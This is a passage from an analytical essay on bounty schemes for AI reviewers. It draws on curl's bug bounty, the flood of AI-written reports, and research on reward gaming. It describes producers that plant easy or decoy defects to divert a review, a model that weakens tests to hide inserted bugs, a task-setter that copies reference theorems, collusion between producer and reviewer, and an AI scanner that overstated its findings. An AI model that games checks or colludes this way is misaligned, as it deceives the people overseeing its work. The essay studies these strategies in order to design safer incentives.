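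Agarwal and colleagues did not test the scheme, and they point out that random review alone does not guarantee that the producer will be careful. The charge must outweigh the gain from carelessness, and careless work must lead to a charge more often than careful work does. The second condition can fail if the reviewer mostly flags sound work.

The scheme also requires a judge that can search unflagged work for defects itself, such as a full set of trusted tests or an expert with enough time. A program that only runs the reviewer's demonstration of a defect can't do this, because the reviewer submits no demonstration for unflagged work.

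### Errors planted by the payer

A payer can avoid that search by planting defects, since it already knows where they are. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) analyses the general problem of paying someone for checking that nobody else can observe.

Rahman's 2010 version of the paper begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who employs Bob to compare the cash in the till with each night's bills. Whether Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch or for reporting none, Bob can earn it without counting. If she pays the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

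Ann's solution is to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage. Airport security uses the same method when it adds images of bombs to baggage inspectors' screens.

The payments depend on how often the payer plants an error. Suppose a check costs the reviewer 1 unit and the payer plants errors in a share s of the pieces. In Rahman's contract, the reviewer earns 1/s for reporting a planted error, 1/(1 − s) for correctly approving a piece without one, and nothing for a wrong answer. If s is 10%, the two payments are 10 and about 1.11 units.

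- A reviewer that checks everything earns 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.11 − 1 = 1 unit per piece on average.
- One that approves everything unread earns 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 unit.
- One that reports everything unread earns 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit.

Checking therefore leaves the reviewer as well off as guessing, and slightly larger payments make checking the better choice. The reward must be larger when planted errors are rarer. If one piece in a hundred contains a planted error, the payment for catching it rises to 100 units.

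Rahman's contract assumes that the payer knows the right answer every time. If it were applied directly to code, it would punish a reviewer for finding a natural defect in a piece where the payer had planted none. A bounty scheme can use planted errors more safely by paying for them automatically and sending all other reports to the judge. In the running example, an accurate reviewer breaks even when 10% of pieces contain a defect. If the payer plants errors in slightly more than 10%, checking remains worthwhile even if the producer makes no mistakes. The payer then spends more than 100 units per hundred pieces on bounties for errors it already knew about, and it must remove any that the reviewer misses.

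Rahman notes that the method breaks down if the worker tells the monitor which answer the payer expects, so the payer should hide planted errors from the producer as well as the reviewer. Defects that the producer plants itself create a different problem, because the payer does not know where they are.

A reviewer may also learn to recognise the payer's style. AIxCC warned teams that they would probably be disqualified if they identified the organisers' code by its authorship patterns or by comparing it with the public version. Some of the planted flaws were still easy to spot as artificial because they were backdoors containing the word "flag", a convention from hacking contests.

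### Estimating recall from planted errors

Planted errors also let the payer estimate recall, because the payer knows how many there are. Suppose the payer plants 50 errors in the 1,000 pieces from the earlier example and the reviewer finds 40 of them, a recall of 80%. The reviewer also finds 150 natural defects. If its recall on natural defects is the same, there are about 188 of them (150/0.8), and it missed about 38.

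This calculation underestimates the number of missed defects if the planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of planted errors but only half of natural defects. Then there were 300 natural defects and it missed 150, about four times the estimate. Planting more errors of the same kind would make the 80% figure more precise but wouldn't correct the underestimate.

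The vulnerabilities planted in the AI Cyber Challenge varied widely in difficulty. Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63, or 86%. Zhang and colleagues later ran a standard fuzzer, a program that tries huge numbers of automatically varied inputs, on the same software. It found 34 of the 63 by itself, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The organisers had made some of the C flaws easy to find so they could test how well the systems repaired them.

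The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 just after the final, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Nobody knows how many other unplanted flaws the software contained, so a payer cannot use the 86% to estimate what share of natural flaws such systems find.

A payer can make the estimate more realistic by modeling the planted errors on defects that earlier reviewers missed, and by reporting recall separately for easy and hard ones. It can also compare the result with an estimate from random review, which samples natural defects directly. In the example, the estimate of missed defects was about 80 from random review and 38 from planted errors. The random sample was so small that chance could explain the gap, but if the gap persists in a larger sample, the planted errors are probably too easy.

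## What software bug bounties showed when AI made reports cheap

In 2025 and 2026, AI tools made bug reports very quick to write, but judging them remained slow. In a software bug bounty, the software's maintainers usually judge the reports. The author of a rejected report normally pays nothing, so the report charge is zero.

### curl's bounty, with and without money

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its record is unusually easy to follow because its founder, Daniel Stenberg, often writes about it and the project tries to publish rejected reports as well as accepted ones.

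The bounty began in April 2019 on HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies, supplied the money. Rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier's (2026) account of a talk by Stenberg. By the end, researchers had earned more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

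For years, more than 15% of the reports to curl's bug bounty described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026). Stenberg blames a surge of made-up reports written by AI, and worse reports from people whom AI had probably misled. Earlier researchers may also have already found the easiest flaws, which would have lowered the share even without AI.

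One report from May 2025 described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol. It included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The function supposedly at fault did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg told his audience that he had wasted far too much time on it.

Stenberg tried milder measures before ending the bounty. He added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming deterred some people, but too few. HackerOne's reputation system did not keep the bad reports out either.

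Others suggested an entry fee, which would have worked like a report charge. Stenberg decided against it because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee would deter some people with real findings.

Stenberg (2025) wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025* that the curl team received twelve reports on HackerOne in one week of December 2025 and confirmed none of them. curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. It also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub.

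The table combines figures from Stenberg's posts and emails. The weekly rates are approximate.

| Period | Bounty | Where reports went | Reports per week | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | 2 | About 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | 3–4 | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | 2 | 1 of 8 |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | 7 | 15–16% |

Reports to curl dropped in February after it ended its bounty, but probably more because it had changed platforms than because it had stopped paying. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) wondered whether the change of platform had caused part of the drop, or whether reporters had not yet found the new address. When curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports, new ones came in at once, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 27, 2026*. By April they were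 arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

The improvement in quality is harder to credit to the end of the bounty. Invented reports were still arriving in February, after the payments had stopped. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April they were no longer a problem, although nearly every report showed signs of AI use. When a reader asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Git and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. These projects probably did not all change their payments at once, so better models are the more plausible explanation.

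Money also does not explain why curl had suffered so badly in the first place. According to HackerOne's figures, reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the previous year. At Stenberg's talk, someone from a project that had never paid a bounty described a 600% rise in reports. Stenberg still suspects money was a large part of curl's problem, but he does not know why curl attracted more abuse than its peers.

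### A minute to write and hours to refute

Turso, a company building a new version of the SQLite database, had the same problem with a different kind of bounty. For almost a year it paid $1,000 for any bug that could corrupt data, provided the reporter extended Turso's testing software to demonstrate it. Five people earned the reward, and Turso later hired one of them. Turso ended the programme in May 2026, after AI-written submissions began to arrive in large numbers.

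In *The Wonders of AI*, the company's announcement, Costa says a bad submission takes perhaps a minute to generate, but the maintainers need hours to read it, understand it and reply. The effect on a bounty can be worked out from the probability of acceptance at which the reporter breaks even. Suppose the bounty is $1,000, the reporter values an hour at $30, and the judge needs two hours per report. The third column shows how long the judge works per accepted report if the reporter breaks even without a charge.

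| Reporter's time per report | Chance of acceptance needed | Judge's time per accepted report | Chance needed with a $100 report charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 30% | 7 hours | 36% |
| 1 hour | 3% | 67 hours | 12% |
| 1 minute | 0.05% | 4,000 hours | 9% |

When a report took ten hours, few people would file one that was probably wrong. When each takes a minute, a reporter can profit even if only one in 2,000 succeeds, but the judge spends about two working years finding it. A $100 entry fee hardly affects a reporter who spends ten hours on a report, but it makes one who spends a minute about 180 times more selective. This makes the fee attractive, although Stenberg rejected it because of practical objections.

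Turso's demonstration requirement had kept the standard high while demonstrations took effort, but AI tools made it easy to produce something that looked like a demonstration. One submitter wrote garbage bytes into a database file and reported that the file was corrupt. Another changed Turso's source code so that it would corrupt the database. A third reported the database's intended function, running SQL statements, as a critical vulnerability.

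Turso tried automatically closing submissions that it suspected came from bots. The bots opened complaints and asked for a person to look again, and other accounts submitted nearly identical reports moments after a rejection. Costa concluded that Turso had to "close the system, or get rid of the incentive", and chose to stop paying.

Good reports also take a lot of work to handle. For each one, curl's team has to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation. By May 2026 the team was getting more than one report a day, most of them long and detailed. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that he spent almost all his working days on them and worried about his colleagues' health. On one day that month, 18 reports arrived, as Stenberg (2026) noted in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, as many as curl used to get in two months.

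Higher-quality reports therefore did not reduce the workload. At the rates in the first table, the number of reports that turned out not to be vulnerabilities rose from about three a week in 2025 to about six a week in the spring of 2026, even though the confirmed share had tripled. Many of those in 2026 did describe ordinary bugs worth fixing.

The curl team eventually refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the maintainers could rest and return to other work. No emergency arose, but nobody knows whether attackers found flaws that researchers would otherwise have reported. From late October, curl asked reporters to submit low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more people could help assess and fix them. Attackers can now see those flaws before a fix is released, and the team accepted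 that risk only for less serious flaws.

### How other programmes responded

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, stopped accepting new submissions in spring 2026. It said too few people were available to fix the flaws that researchers were finding. The fund had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% for discoveries and 20% for repairs, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne said that this split no longer suited open-source projects. Node.js paused its own bounty program because it had depended on the fund, according to *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

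In May, HackerOne also cut the fund's rewards from $9,250 to $2,257 for a critical flaw and from $1,843 to $297 for a medium one, as Lyons (2026) reported in *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*. At least one researcher received the lower rate for a flaw reported months earlier. Cutting rewards after the work is done saves money once, but it gives researchers less reason to trust the next offer.

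GitHub reserved its largest rewards for researchers who had already found flaws. From 27 July 2026, its public programme pays $10,000 for a critical flaw, while an invitation-only programme pays at least $30,000. Researchers qualify for the invitation-only programme by finding one critical flaw, two high-severity ones, four medium ones or seven low ones. GitHub (2026) also requires a minimum score on HackerOne's measure of a researcher's record. Newcomers without that score can file up to four reports to establish one. This limit makes mass submission from one account pointless, but it is less effective against someone who opens many accounts. In Costa's terms, GitHub closed part of the system and moved much of the incentive into that part.

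Before these changes, a critical flaw earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more in GitHub's public programme, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). GitHub promised to pay the old rates for reports already in the queue.

Google lowered most bounty payments for bugs in its Chrome browser and asked for short reports containing a reproducer, a file or program that triggers the bug. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Google said that AI had made detailed write-ups effortless and that its own tools could now explain bugs and suggest repairs. It still expected its total bounty payments to rise in 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

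In March, Google's separate bounty for its open-source software also began requiring stronger evidence for some classes of report, such as a reproduction in Google's automated testing system or a fix that the project had already accepted (CSO Online, 2026). But on 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in this software and promised an update in early 2027. Google blamed a sharp rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*.

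At curl, by contrast, invented reports had almost disappeared months earlier. Researchers everywhere had access to the same improved models, but Google was still paying bounties and curl was not. Money may therefore still attract people who submit whatever a model gives them. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two programmes cover different software and may draw different reporters.

### Real findings among the flood

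HackerOne's own figures don't show a fall in the quality of the reports it receives. In March 2026 it received 46,947 reports, 76% more than a year earlier, and about 25% were valid, the same share as before. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, Rice, the company's chief technology officer, says the share of valid findings that were critical or high-severity rose to 32%, from a usual 26–28%. The article promotes HackerOne's service for checking reports.

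The total number of reports grew while the share that were valid held steady, so valid and invalid reports both increased. Judging by the figures, there were about 5,000 more valid reports a month than a year earlier and about 15,000 more invalid ones. Organisations repaired only 19% more flaws, so the backlog of real flaws also grew.

AI also helped curl while the bounty was still running. Tsai notes in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. In December 2025, Stenberg (2025) wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* that AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication. Rejecting all AI-written reports would have excluded these findings along with the fabricated ones.

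In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic using the company's code scanner found one of curl's worst flaws in years. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. The curl team confirmed the report within hours and brought forward its next release.

In November the same scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl at once, without any bounty. Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five of them. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. The team had also begun using a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the number it confirmed.

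The scanner's value as a reviewer depends on what the payer wants. In 41 of 45 cases (91%), it correctly reported something that needed fixing, but it was right about a vulnerability in only 11%. A bounty for any bug would have paid for nearly all its reports, while a bounty for vulnerabilities would have rejected most of them. The scanner overstated its findings without being paid for each one, so removing a bounty will not stop every reviewer from doing the same.

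Apple's response shows how a limit on reports can block an important one. In 2026, Apple capped the number of reports a researcher could have open at once. The security company Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. One of the bugs could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac, but the cap prevented Bynario from reporting it, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). Bynario had sent Apple only 13 reports in 2025 and 2026 before reaching the limit.

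Bynario's chief executive said the flaw could sell for $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market, according to Bitdefender's *Apple’s bug bounty program is drowning in so much AI slop*. Apple received the details after the *Financial Times* asked about the case. Apple says researchers can easily request a higher limit, as 9to5Mac reported, so the cap was not necessarily final. But the cap applied to reports regardless of their importance, and the serious flaw came late in the queue.

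### What carries over to AI reviewers

A payer running its own AI reviewers faces the same problem whenever a person has to read the reports, because a model can produce suspected defects far faster than an expert can refute them, even if each is plausible.

The gap is much smaller when a program can do the first check. curl had few problems with bad pull requests during the worst months of its bounty, because about 200 automated checks ran before a person had to look at one. A payer can similarly require each report to include a test that runs, and show people only the reports that pass this automated check. Turso's experience suggests two precautions. The judge should run the test on an untouched copy of the work, since a reviewer that can edit the code can create the defect it reports. The payer should also define correct behaviour, since a reviewer could otherwise submit a test that demonstrates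 correct behaviour and report it as a defect.

A charge for reporting is easy to collect inside a pipeline because the payer can deduct units from a reviewer's score without handling foreign payments or refunds. A reviewer also cannot escape its record by opening a new account unless the system lets it create more agents. The main remaining objection is that a high charge also discourages reviewers from reporting real defects they are unsure about.

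Screening AI reviewers by reputation needs more care. GitHub's threshold relies on a researcher's past reports to predict the next ones. All copies of one model share the same weights, so a payer can pool thousands of their reports and measure the model's reliability quickly. But that record may stop being useful when the developer updates the model or changes its instructions. At curl, AI-assisted reports went from mostly worthless to mostly accurate within a few months, and a threshold based on the earlier ones would have kept out much of the later work.

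curl's bounty influenced who pointed their tools at curl, but it did not train those tools. In a training pipeline, the developer chooses the reviewers and the reward changes the models themselves. curl's experience is therefore good evidence about the burden on judges but weak evidence about what a model would learn from a bounty. An AI reviewer in a pipeline also normally has no black market where it could sell a finding that the payer refused to consider.

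A pipeline may still need to cap reports because the judge's time is limited. Apple's case suggests letting a reviewer replace a waiting report with a more serious one, or reserving some capacity for urgent findings. Either rule gives the reviewer another reason to exaggerate severity, so the judge would have to penalise false claims of urgency.

Repairs could become the next bottleneck, as they did for the Internet Bug Bounty. An AI producer can write a repair in minutes, but someone still has to check it. TechRadar describes a test by researchers at the security company 1Password in which about half of AI-written repairs left at least one way to exploit the original flaw. Each accepted report can therefore give the reviewers a repair to check as well.

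## Producers that plant easy defects

The people who flooded software bounties could only report flaws that others had written, but a producer can also create them. In the running example, a producer without a partner has no reason to plant defects, because it loses 4 units for each accepted report and the bounty goes to the reviewer. It does have a reason if it earns credit for the repair, if an easy defect diverts the review from a serious one, or if its reward depends on how often other agents find or solve what it planted.

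### Credit for the repair

Suppose the payer adds a credit of 6 units for each accepted defect that the producer repairs. The producer knows where the planted defects are, so repairing them takes almost no effort. After the producer's charge of 4 units, each planted defect that the reviewer finds earns the producer 6 − 4 = 2 units, and defects that are easier to find are more likely to earn this gain. The charge removes the gain only if it exceeds the credit.

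A charge just above the credit stops deliberate planting but can still fail to deter carelessness. In the inspection game, carelessness saved the producer G = 2 units, and the reviewer had to check a share G/L of the work to deter it, where L is the charge. A repair credit K lowers the effective charge to L − K, which raises the share to G/(L − K). With a charge of 4, the reviewer must check 50% of the work with no credit, 67% with a credit of 1, and all of it with a credit of 2. With a credit of 3, no amount of checking is enough.

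The charge must also cover defects that the producer reports itself. Otherwise it could plant a defect, report it and repair it before the reviewer looked. The producer also must not decide which reported defects are valid. In Microsoft's *Yet another experiment in motivating people to find and fix bugs* (2009), a programmer describes personally paying testers for each bug they found that the programmer then fixed. The post notes that the programmer could avoid paying by marking real bugs as invalid.

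Evidence from human programmers is mostly anecdotal. Willison (2002), in *You can't win*, quotes the blog Joel on Software, which argued that organisations often reward people for writing a lot of code and fixing a lot of bugs, so the best way to get ahead is to write faulty code and then fix it. On a programmers' mailing list, blair (1998) replied to a story about a consulting firm that paid its staff a bonus for documenting and fixing bugs in their own programs. The following year, they recorded about ten times as many bugs. The firm is unnamed, and its staff may simply have started recording bugs they used to fix quietly.

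In the closest AI case, *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026), the researchers trained a model to answer a question, argue against its own answer, judge that argument and then give a final answer. Rewarding corrections gives the model an incentive to make its first answer worse. The researchers report seeing this in their own code but give no figures.

Their final reward removes the incentive to start with a wrong answer. A correct first answer earns 1 point. A correct final answer earns 1 point, or 2 if both the first answer and the argument against it were wrong. A model that is right throughout therefore earns 2 points, and one that starts wrong and recovers also earns at most 2, not counting a small bonus for judging the argument correctly. The researchers also checked that first answers had not got worse. With training, the share that were correct rose from 53.3% to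 55.6% on one base model and from 27.0% to 36.9% on another.

A large bonus for corrections does not always lead to planting. For comparison, Abbasloo and Cheng trained models with SCoRe, an earlier method that gives 1 point for each correct attempt and a bonus of 10 for going from wrong to right. A wrong attempt followed by a right one therefore earns 11 points, compared with 2 for two right attempts. These models' first answers were also more accurate than before training. SCoRe penalises drift from the original model, especially in the first attempt early in training, which may have kept the models from learning to get the first attempt wrong on purpose.

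*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general rule for agents that work through long tasks. After each step, a program reruns the task's acceptance checks, and the agent earns or loses reward in proportion to the change in the share that pass. The agent loses as much for breaking something as it earns for repairing it, so its total reward depends only on how much that share changed from start to finish. The rule cannot catch damage that the checks do not cover.

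Equal payments make planting unprofitable, but they give the producer no reason to get the work right the first time. *Progress-SQL* (2026) shows the effect in a model that writes database queries and receives feedback between attempts. Later corrections normally earned less. When the researchers removed this reduction, the model came to rely on longer chains of corrections and performed much worse with a single attempt.

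Ma and colleagues found that reducing rewards over time made agents finish sooner but fail more of the hard tasks. Charging the producer slightly more for a defect than the credit for repairing it avoids this problem, because it penalises defects without penalising long work.

### A decoy for a limited review

Now suppose there is no repair credit, but the work already contains a serious defect. The payer charges the producer 40 units for a serious defect and 4 for a minor one, and pays the reviewer 10 for either. The reviewer has time for one report and finds the serious defect 60% of the time. The producer can add a minor defect that the reviewer always finds first.

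| | Producer's average charge | Reviewer's average bounty | Chance the serious defect survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoy | 24 | 6 | 40% |
| Decoy, and the review stops after one report | 4 | 10 | 100% |
| Decoy, and the review resumes after the first report | 28 | 16 | 40% |

The decoy saves the producer 20 units and earns the reviewer an extra 4, although they have no agreement with each other. The payer's records show a successful review.

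A decoy benefits the producer whenever the charge for it is lower than the average charge it prevents, which is 24 units here. Grading charges by severity creates this incentive. If every defect carried a charge of 4 units, the producer would lose 4 for certain to avoid a 60% chance of losing 4. *RLAC* has this protection because the producer loses its whole reward for even a minor false claim in a biography. A flat charge does not always remove the incentive, since a serious defect may also require more rework. If that rework adds a loss of 10 units, the producer stands to lose 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 units on average, and a 4-unit decoy is worthwhile again.

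Resuming the review after each accepted report makes a single decoy worthless, but a producer can plant several. Suppose the reviewer can file up to five reports and would still have a 60% chance of finding the serious defect if there were no decoys. Planting five decoys then costs the producer 20 units and saves it 24. The payer could instead not count minor defects toward the report limit, or have the producer repair them and then start a new review with its own time allowance.

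A producer can learn to plant easy defects during training without planning to. If several of its attempts contain the same serious defect, the attempts that also contain an obvious minor defect lose 4 units on average instead of 24, so the training updates make the two defects more likely to appear together.

### A model rewarded for inserting bugs

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) reward a model for inserting bugs that are hard, but not impossible, to repair. The same 32-billion-parameter model inserts and repairs the bugs. To insert one, it receives a working software project, finds out how to run the project's tests, breaks something, and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the bug. Automatic checks confirm, for example, that the bug makes enough previously passing tests fail and that every changed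 file contributes to the failure.

As the solver, the model sees the broken project and the tests that the inserter removed or weakened. It typically makes eight separate attempts at a repair, each earning 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the inserter earns

1 − (1 + α)s when s is between 0 and 1, and −α when s is exactly 0 or 1.

The researchers set α to 0.8. A bug that fails the automatic checks earns −1.

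| Successful repairs out of 8 | Inserter's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.1 |
| 6 | −0.35 |
| 8 | −0.8 |

One success in eight pays best, but aiming for it is risky, because a bug that the solver can repair one time in eight will defeat all eight attempts about a third of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the inserter's average reward is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸.

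The last term reflects the risk that every attempt fails. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2. With eight attempts, the formula gives a best target of about 0.26, though any target between 0.2 and 0.3 earns nearly as much.

Training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The model also did better than a copy trained instead on problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected.

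When simply told to write bugs, the model defaulted to one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least from these. Telling the model to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing such removals with reversals of past changes to the project worked best. One-line bugs would suit a producer seeking repair credits, because they take little effort to write or repair.

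The solve rate contributed little to these gains. When the researchers instead gave the inserter a reward of 1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any that did not, the results were almost as good. They suspect that the inserter can learn too little from one noisy number about what makes a bug difficult.

A later replication, *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), gained less. It applied the method to a different model, starting from 101 software problems, and the model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose only from 27.7% to 29.1%. In a separate test, a solver had four attempts at each of 63 inserted bugs. It failed every attempt on 47 bugs, succeeded every time on 3, and had mixed results on 13. The reward above would have penalized the inserter for the 50 bugs that the solver always or never fixed. Not all of the 47 unfixed bugs were impossible, since a stronger model repaired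 17 of them at least once in four attempts.

### How an inserter could profit without teaching the solver

Wei and colleagues argue that bug insertion differs from chess, where each player can improve only by playing better against the other. The inserter controls both the bug and the tests that define it, so it could make repairs pass at random, at the rate that earns it the most reward, whatever the solver does. The solver would then learn nothing useful. Banning random tests would not solve the problem in principle, because the inserter could hide unpredictable behaviour in code too tangled for the solver to understand.

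An inserter with less freedom could keep making a single kind of task harder. For example, if the solver struggles with long multiplication, a task-setter can keep adding digits to hold the success rate at its target. The solver would then practise only that narrow skill indefinitely.

These strategies are theoretical. The researchers do not report that their model used them, and they note that a model without information about how its training works might never arrive at them. A cruder kind of gaming appeared in a related experiment, *CompassPlay* (2026), in which one model sets theorems for another to prove. *CompassPlay* rewarded the task-setter when training on its theorem would change the solver in much the same way as training on a reference proof. The task-setter had access to the theorem that the reference proof establishes, and by the 75th round 96% of its eligible tasks were near-copies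 of that theorem. Under a reward for difficulty, the share of copies fell below 1%. Multiplying the original reward by a measure of novelty also suppressed the copying.

Wei and colleagues recommend basing the bugs on a large, varied collection of real code and keeping the inserter close to the strategy in its original instructions. They would train it enough to pass the checks and roughly judge difficulty, but stop well before it masters the game. They also advise against using this kind of training to improve a model's use of human language.

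Liang and colleagues changed the inserter's reward so that a bug counts only if it is useful for training. In most cases, this means a stronger model must repair the bug more often than the solver does. A bug whose outcome depends on chance gives neither model an advantage, so it should qualify less often. But each model gets only four attempts, so about a third of the bugs that each has a 50% chance of repairing would qualify by luck. The full system reached 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 29.9% for a version that had the stronger model's help but kept the original inserter reward. The two versions also selected tasks differently, so the new reward may not explain the whole gap.

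A producer that plants defects to profit from a reviewer's bounty differs from this inserter. Inserting bugs is the inserter's job, the payer has a copy of every change, and nobody uses the broken code. The producer hides what it has done and leaves the defects in work that the payer wants to use. It also wants the reviewer to find an easy defect every time, while the inserter does best when about three in four repairs fail. The experiment shows that a model can learn to write working bugs and hide them from tests when asked, but it is weak evidence about whether a producer would start planting them because a bounty scheme happened to make this profitable.

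### Rat tails and rules against authors

People can exploit a bounty by creating the thing it is meant to eliminate, as happened in colonial Hanoi. In 1902, French officials who feared that rats would bring plague to the city offered a bounty for killing them. They paid about a penny per tail because they did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall. After about three months, they noticed live rats without tails outside the city, the historian Michael Vann said in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018). Investigators found farms in nearby villages that bred rats for their tails. Officials later discovered a black market supplied with rats from all over northern Vietnam.

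A tail did not prove that the rat was dead or that it came from Hanoi. Similarly, a test that demonstrates a defect proves that the defect exists but not how it got there. The rat farmers could also claim the bounty themselves, and they paid nothing for the rats they bred.

Software bounties try to prevent this by excluding the people who wrote the code. Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program* does not pay employees, contractors, or anyone who wrote the faulty code or helped contribute it. Hex-Rays' *Bug Bounty*, which pays $3,000 for certain flaws in the company's code-analysis tools, excludes employees and their families. Such rules cannot stop an author from telling a friend about a flaw so that the friend can claim the money.

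There seems to be no public, documented case of anyone planting a software flaw to collect a security bounty. The nearest is a HackerOne employee who copied other people's reports of real flaws and submitted them for payment, according to Vice's *Bug Bounty Platform's Employee Abused Internal Access to Steal Bounties*. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Defect Black Market* (2008) tells an anonymised story of programmers who planted bugs for a bonus, working with the testers who found them. The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because a planted flaw can look exactly like an honest mistake.

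### Checking who introduced a defect, and when

A payer can make newly introduced defects less profitable, without accusing anyone, by giving its own tools the first chance to find them. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates* (2020) introduced a four-day grace period for this, starting when a faulty change entered the code. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) extended this period to seven days because outside researchers were racing the internal tools and duplicate reports were increasing. Mozilla did not design the rule to stop planting, but the rule would also make an easy planted flaw unlikely to earn a bounty, since the internal tools would probably find it first.

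Withholding repair credit from whoever introduced a defect requires tracing the defect's origin. Software projects record each change as a commit, with its author and date. The standard tracing method, SZZ, finds the commits that last changed the lines a repair deleted or altered. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) points out that this fails when a repair only adds lines, because there are no earlier lines to trace. SZZ can also wrongly identify a harmless commit that only reorganised the code as the source of the defect.

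A defect's origin may even be in a different file from its repair. A programmer might rename a function and forget to update the code that calls it. The repair then changes the calling code, whose history does not lead back to the renaming. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in more than 13% of the Linux kernel cases in an earlier study, the faulty commit and the repair had no files in common.

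AI agents now trace the origins of bugs better than older methods do. Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code a project's history and a bug fix, and asked which commit had introduced the bug. Across 79 bugs in Java code, it scored 0.771 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The next best method scored 0.696. After the researchers corrected wrong answers and unclear definitions in the test set, Claude Code scored 0.938. Each attempt was limited to ten minutes and about $5, so tracing would add little to the cost of a large bounty.

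The method may work less well on defects planted deliberately. In about 80% of runs, Claude Code first read the list of commits and used their descriptions to choose which ones to inspect. A producer could try to hide a planted defect by giving the commit a misleading description. The test cases can't show whether this would work, because they came from repairs in which developers had openly named the faulty commit.

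When a team of agents produces the work, a defect may also have several causes. One agent may write an ambiguous specification, another may implement it badly, and the program may fail only when a third uses it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the decisive step as one whose correction would have prevented the failure, and notes that several steps can qualify. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that people who label such failures by hand often disagree about which agent was responsible. A payer that charges only the agent whose code failed may punish the wrong one and let the agent that caused the problem collect credit for repairing it.

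Even a perfect trace shows only who made a change and when, not whether the defect was deliberate. A payer can avoid judging intent by refusing producers repair credit for any defect they introduced themselves, even by accident. It can also track the quality of work before review, as Abbasloo and Cheng did with first answers. If the share of defective submissions rises from 25% to 40% after the payer introduces a repair credit, and most of the new defects are easy to find, the credit is probably doing harm, even if the payer can't prove that any particular defect was planted.

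## Producer and reviewer that share the proceeds

A producer that plants defects alone can't be sure the reviewer will find them, but if the two cooperate, the producer can tell the reviewer where to look and they can split the bounty. The reviewer can also agree not to report a real defect in return for a favour from the producer. A higher bounty makes planting defects more attractive and hiding them less attractive, so the payer has to keep the bounty within a range.

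### The safe range for a bounty

If the two agents can pass units or favours to each other without loss, both can gain from any arrangement that raises their combined reward, because they can split the increase.

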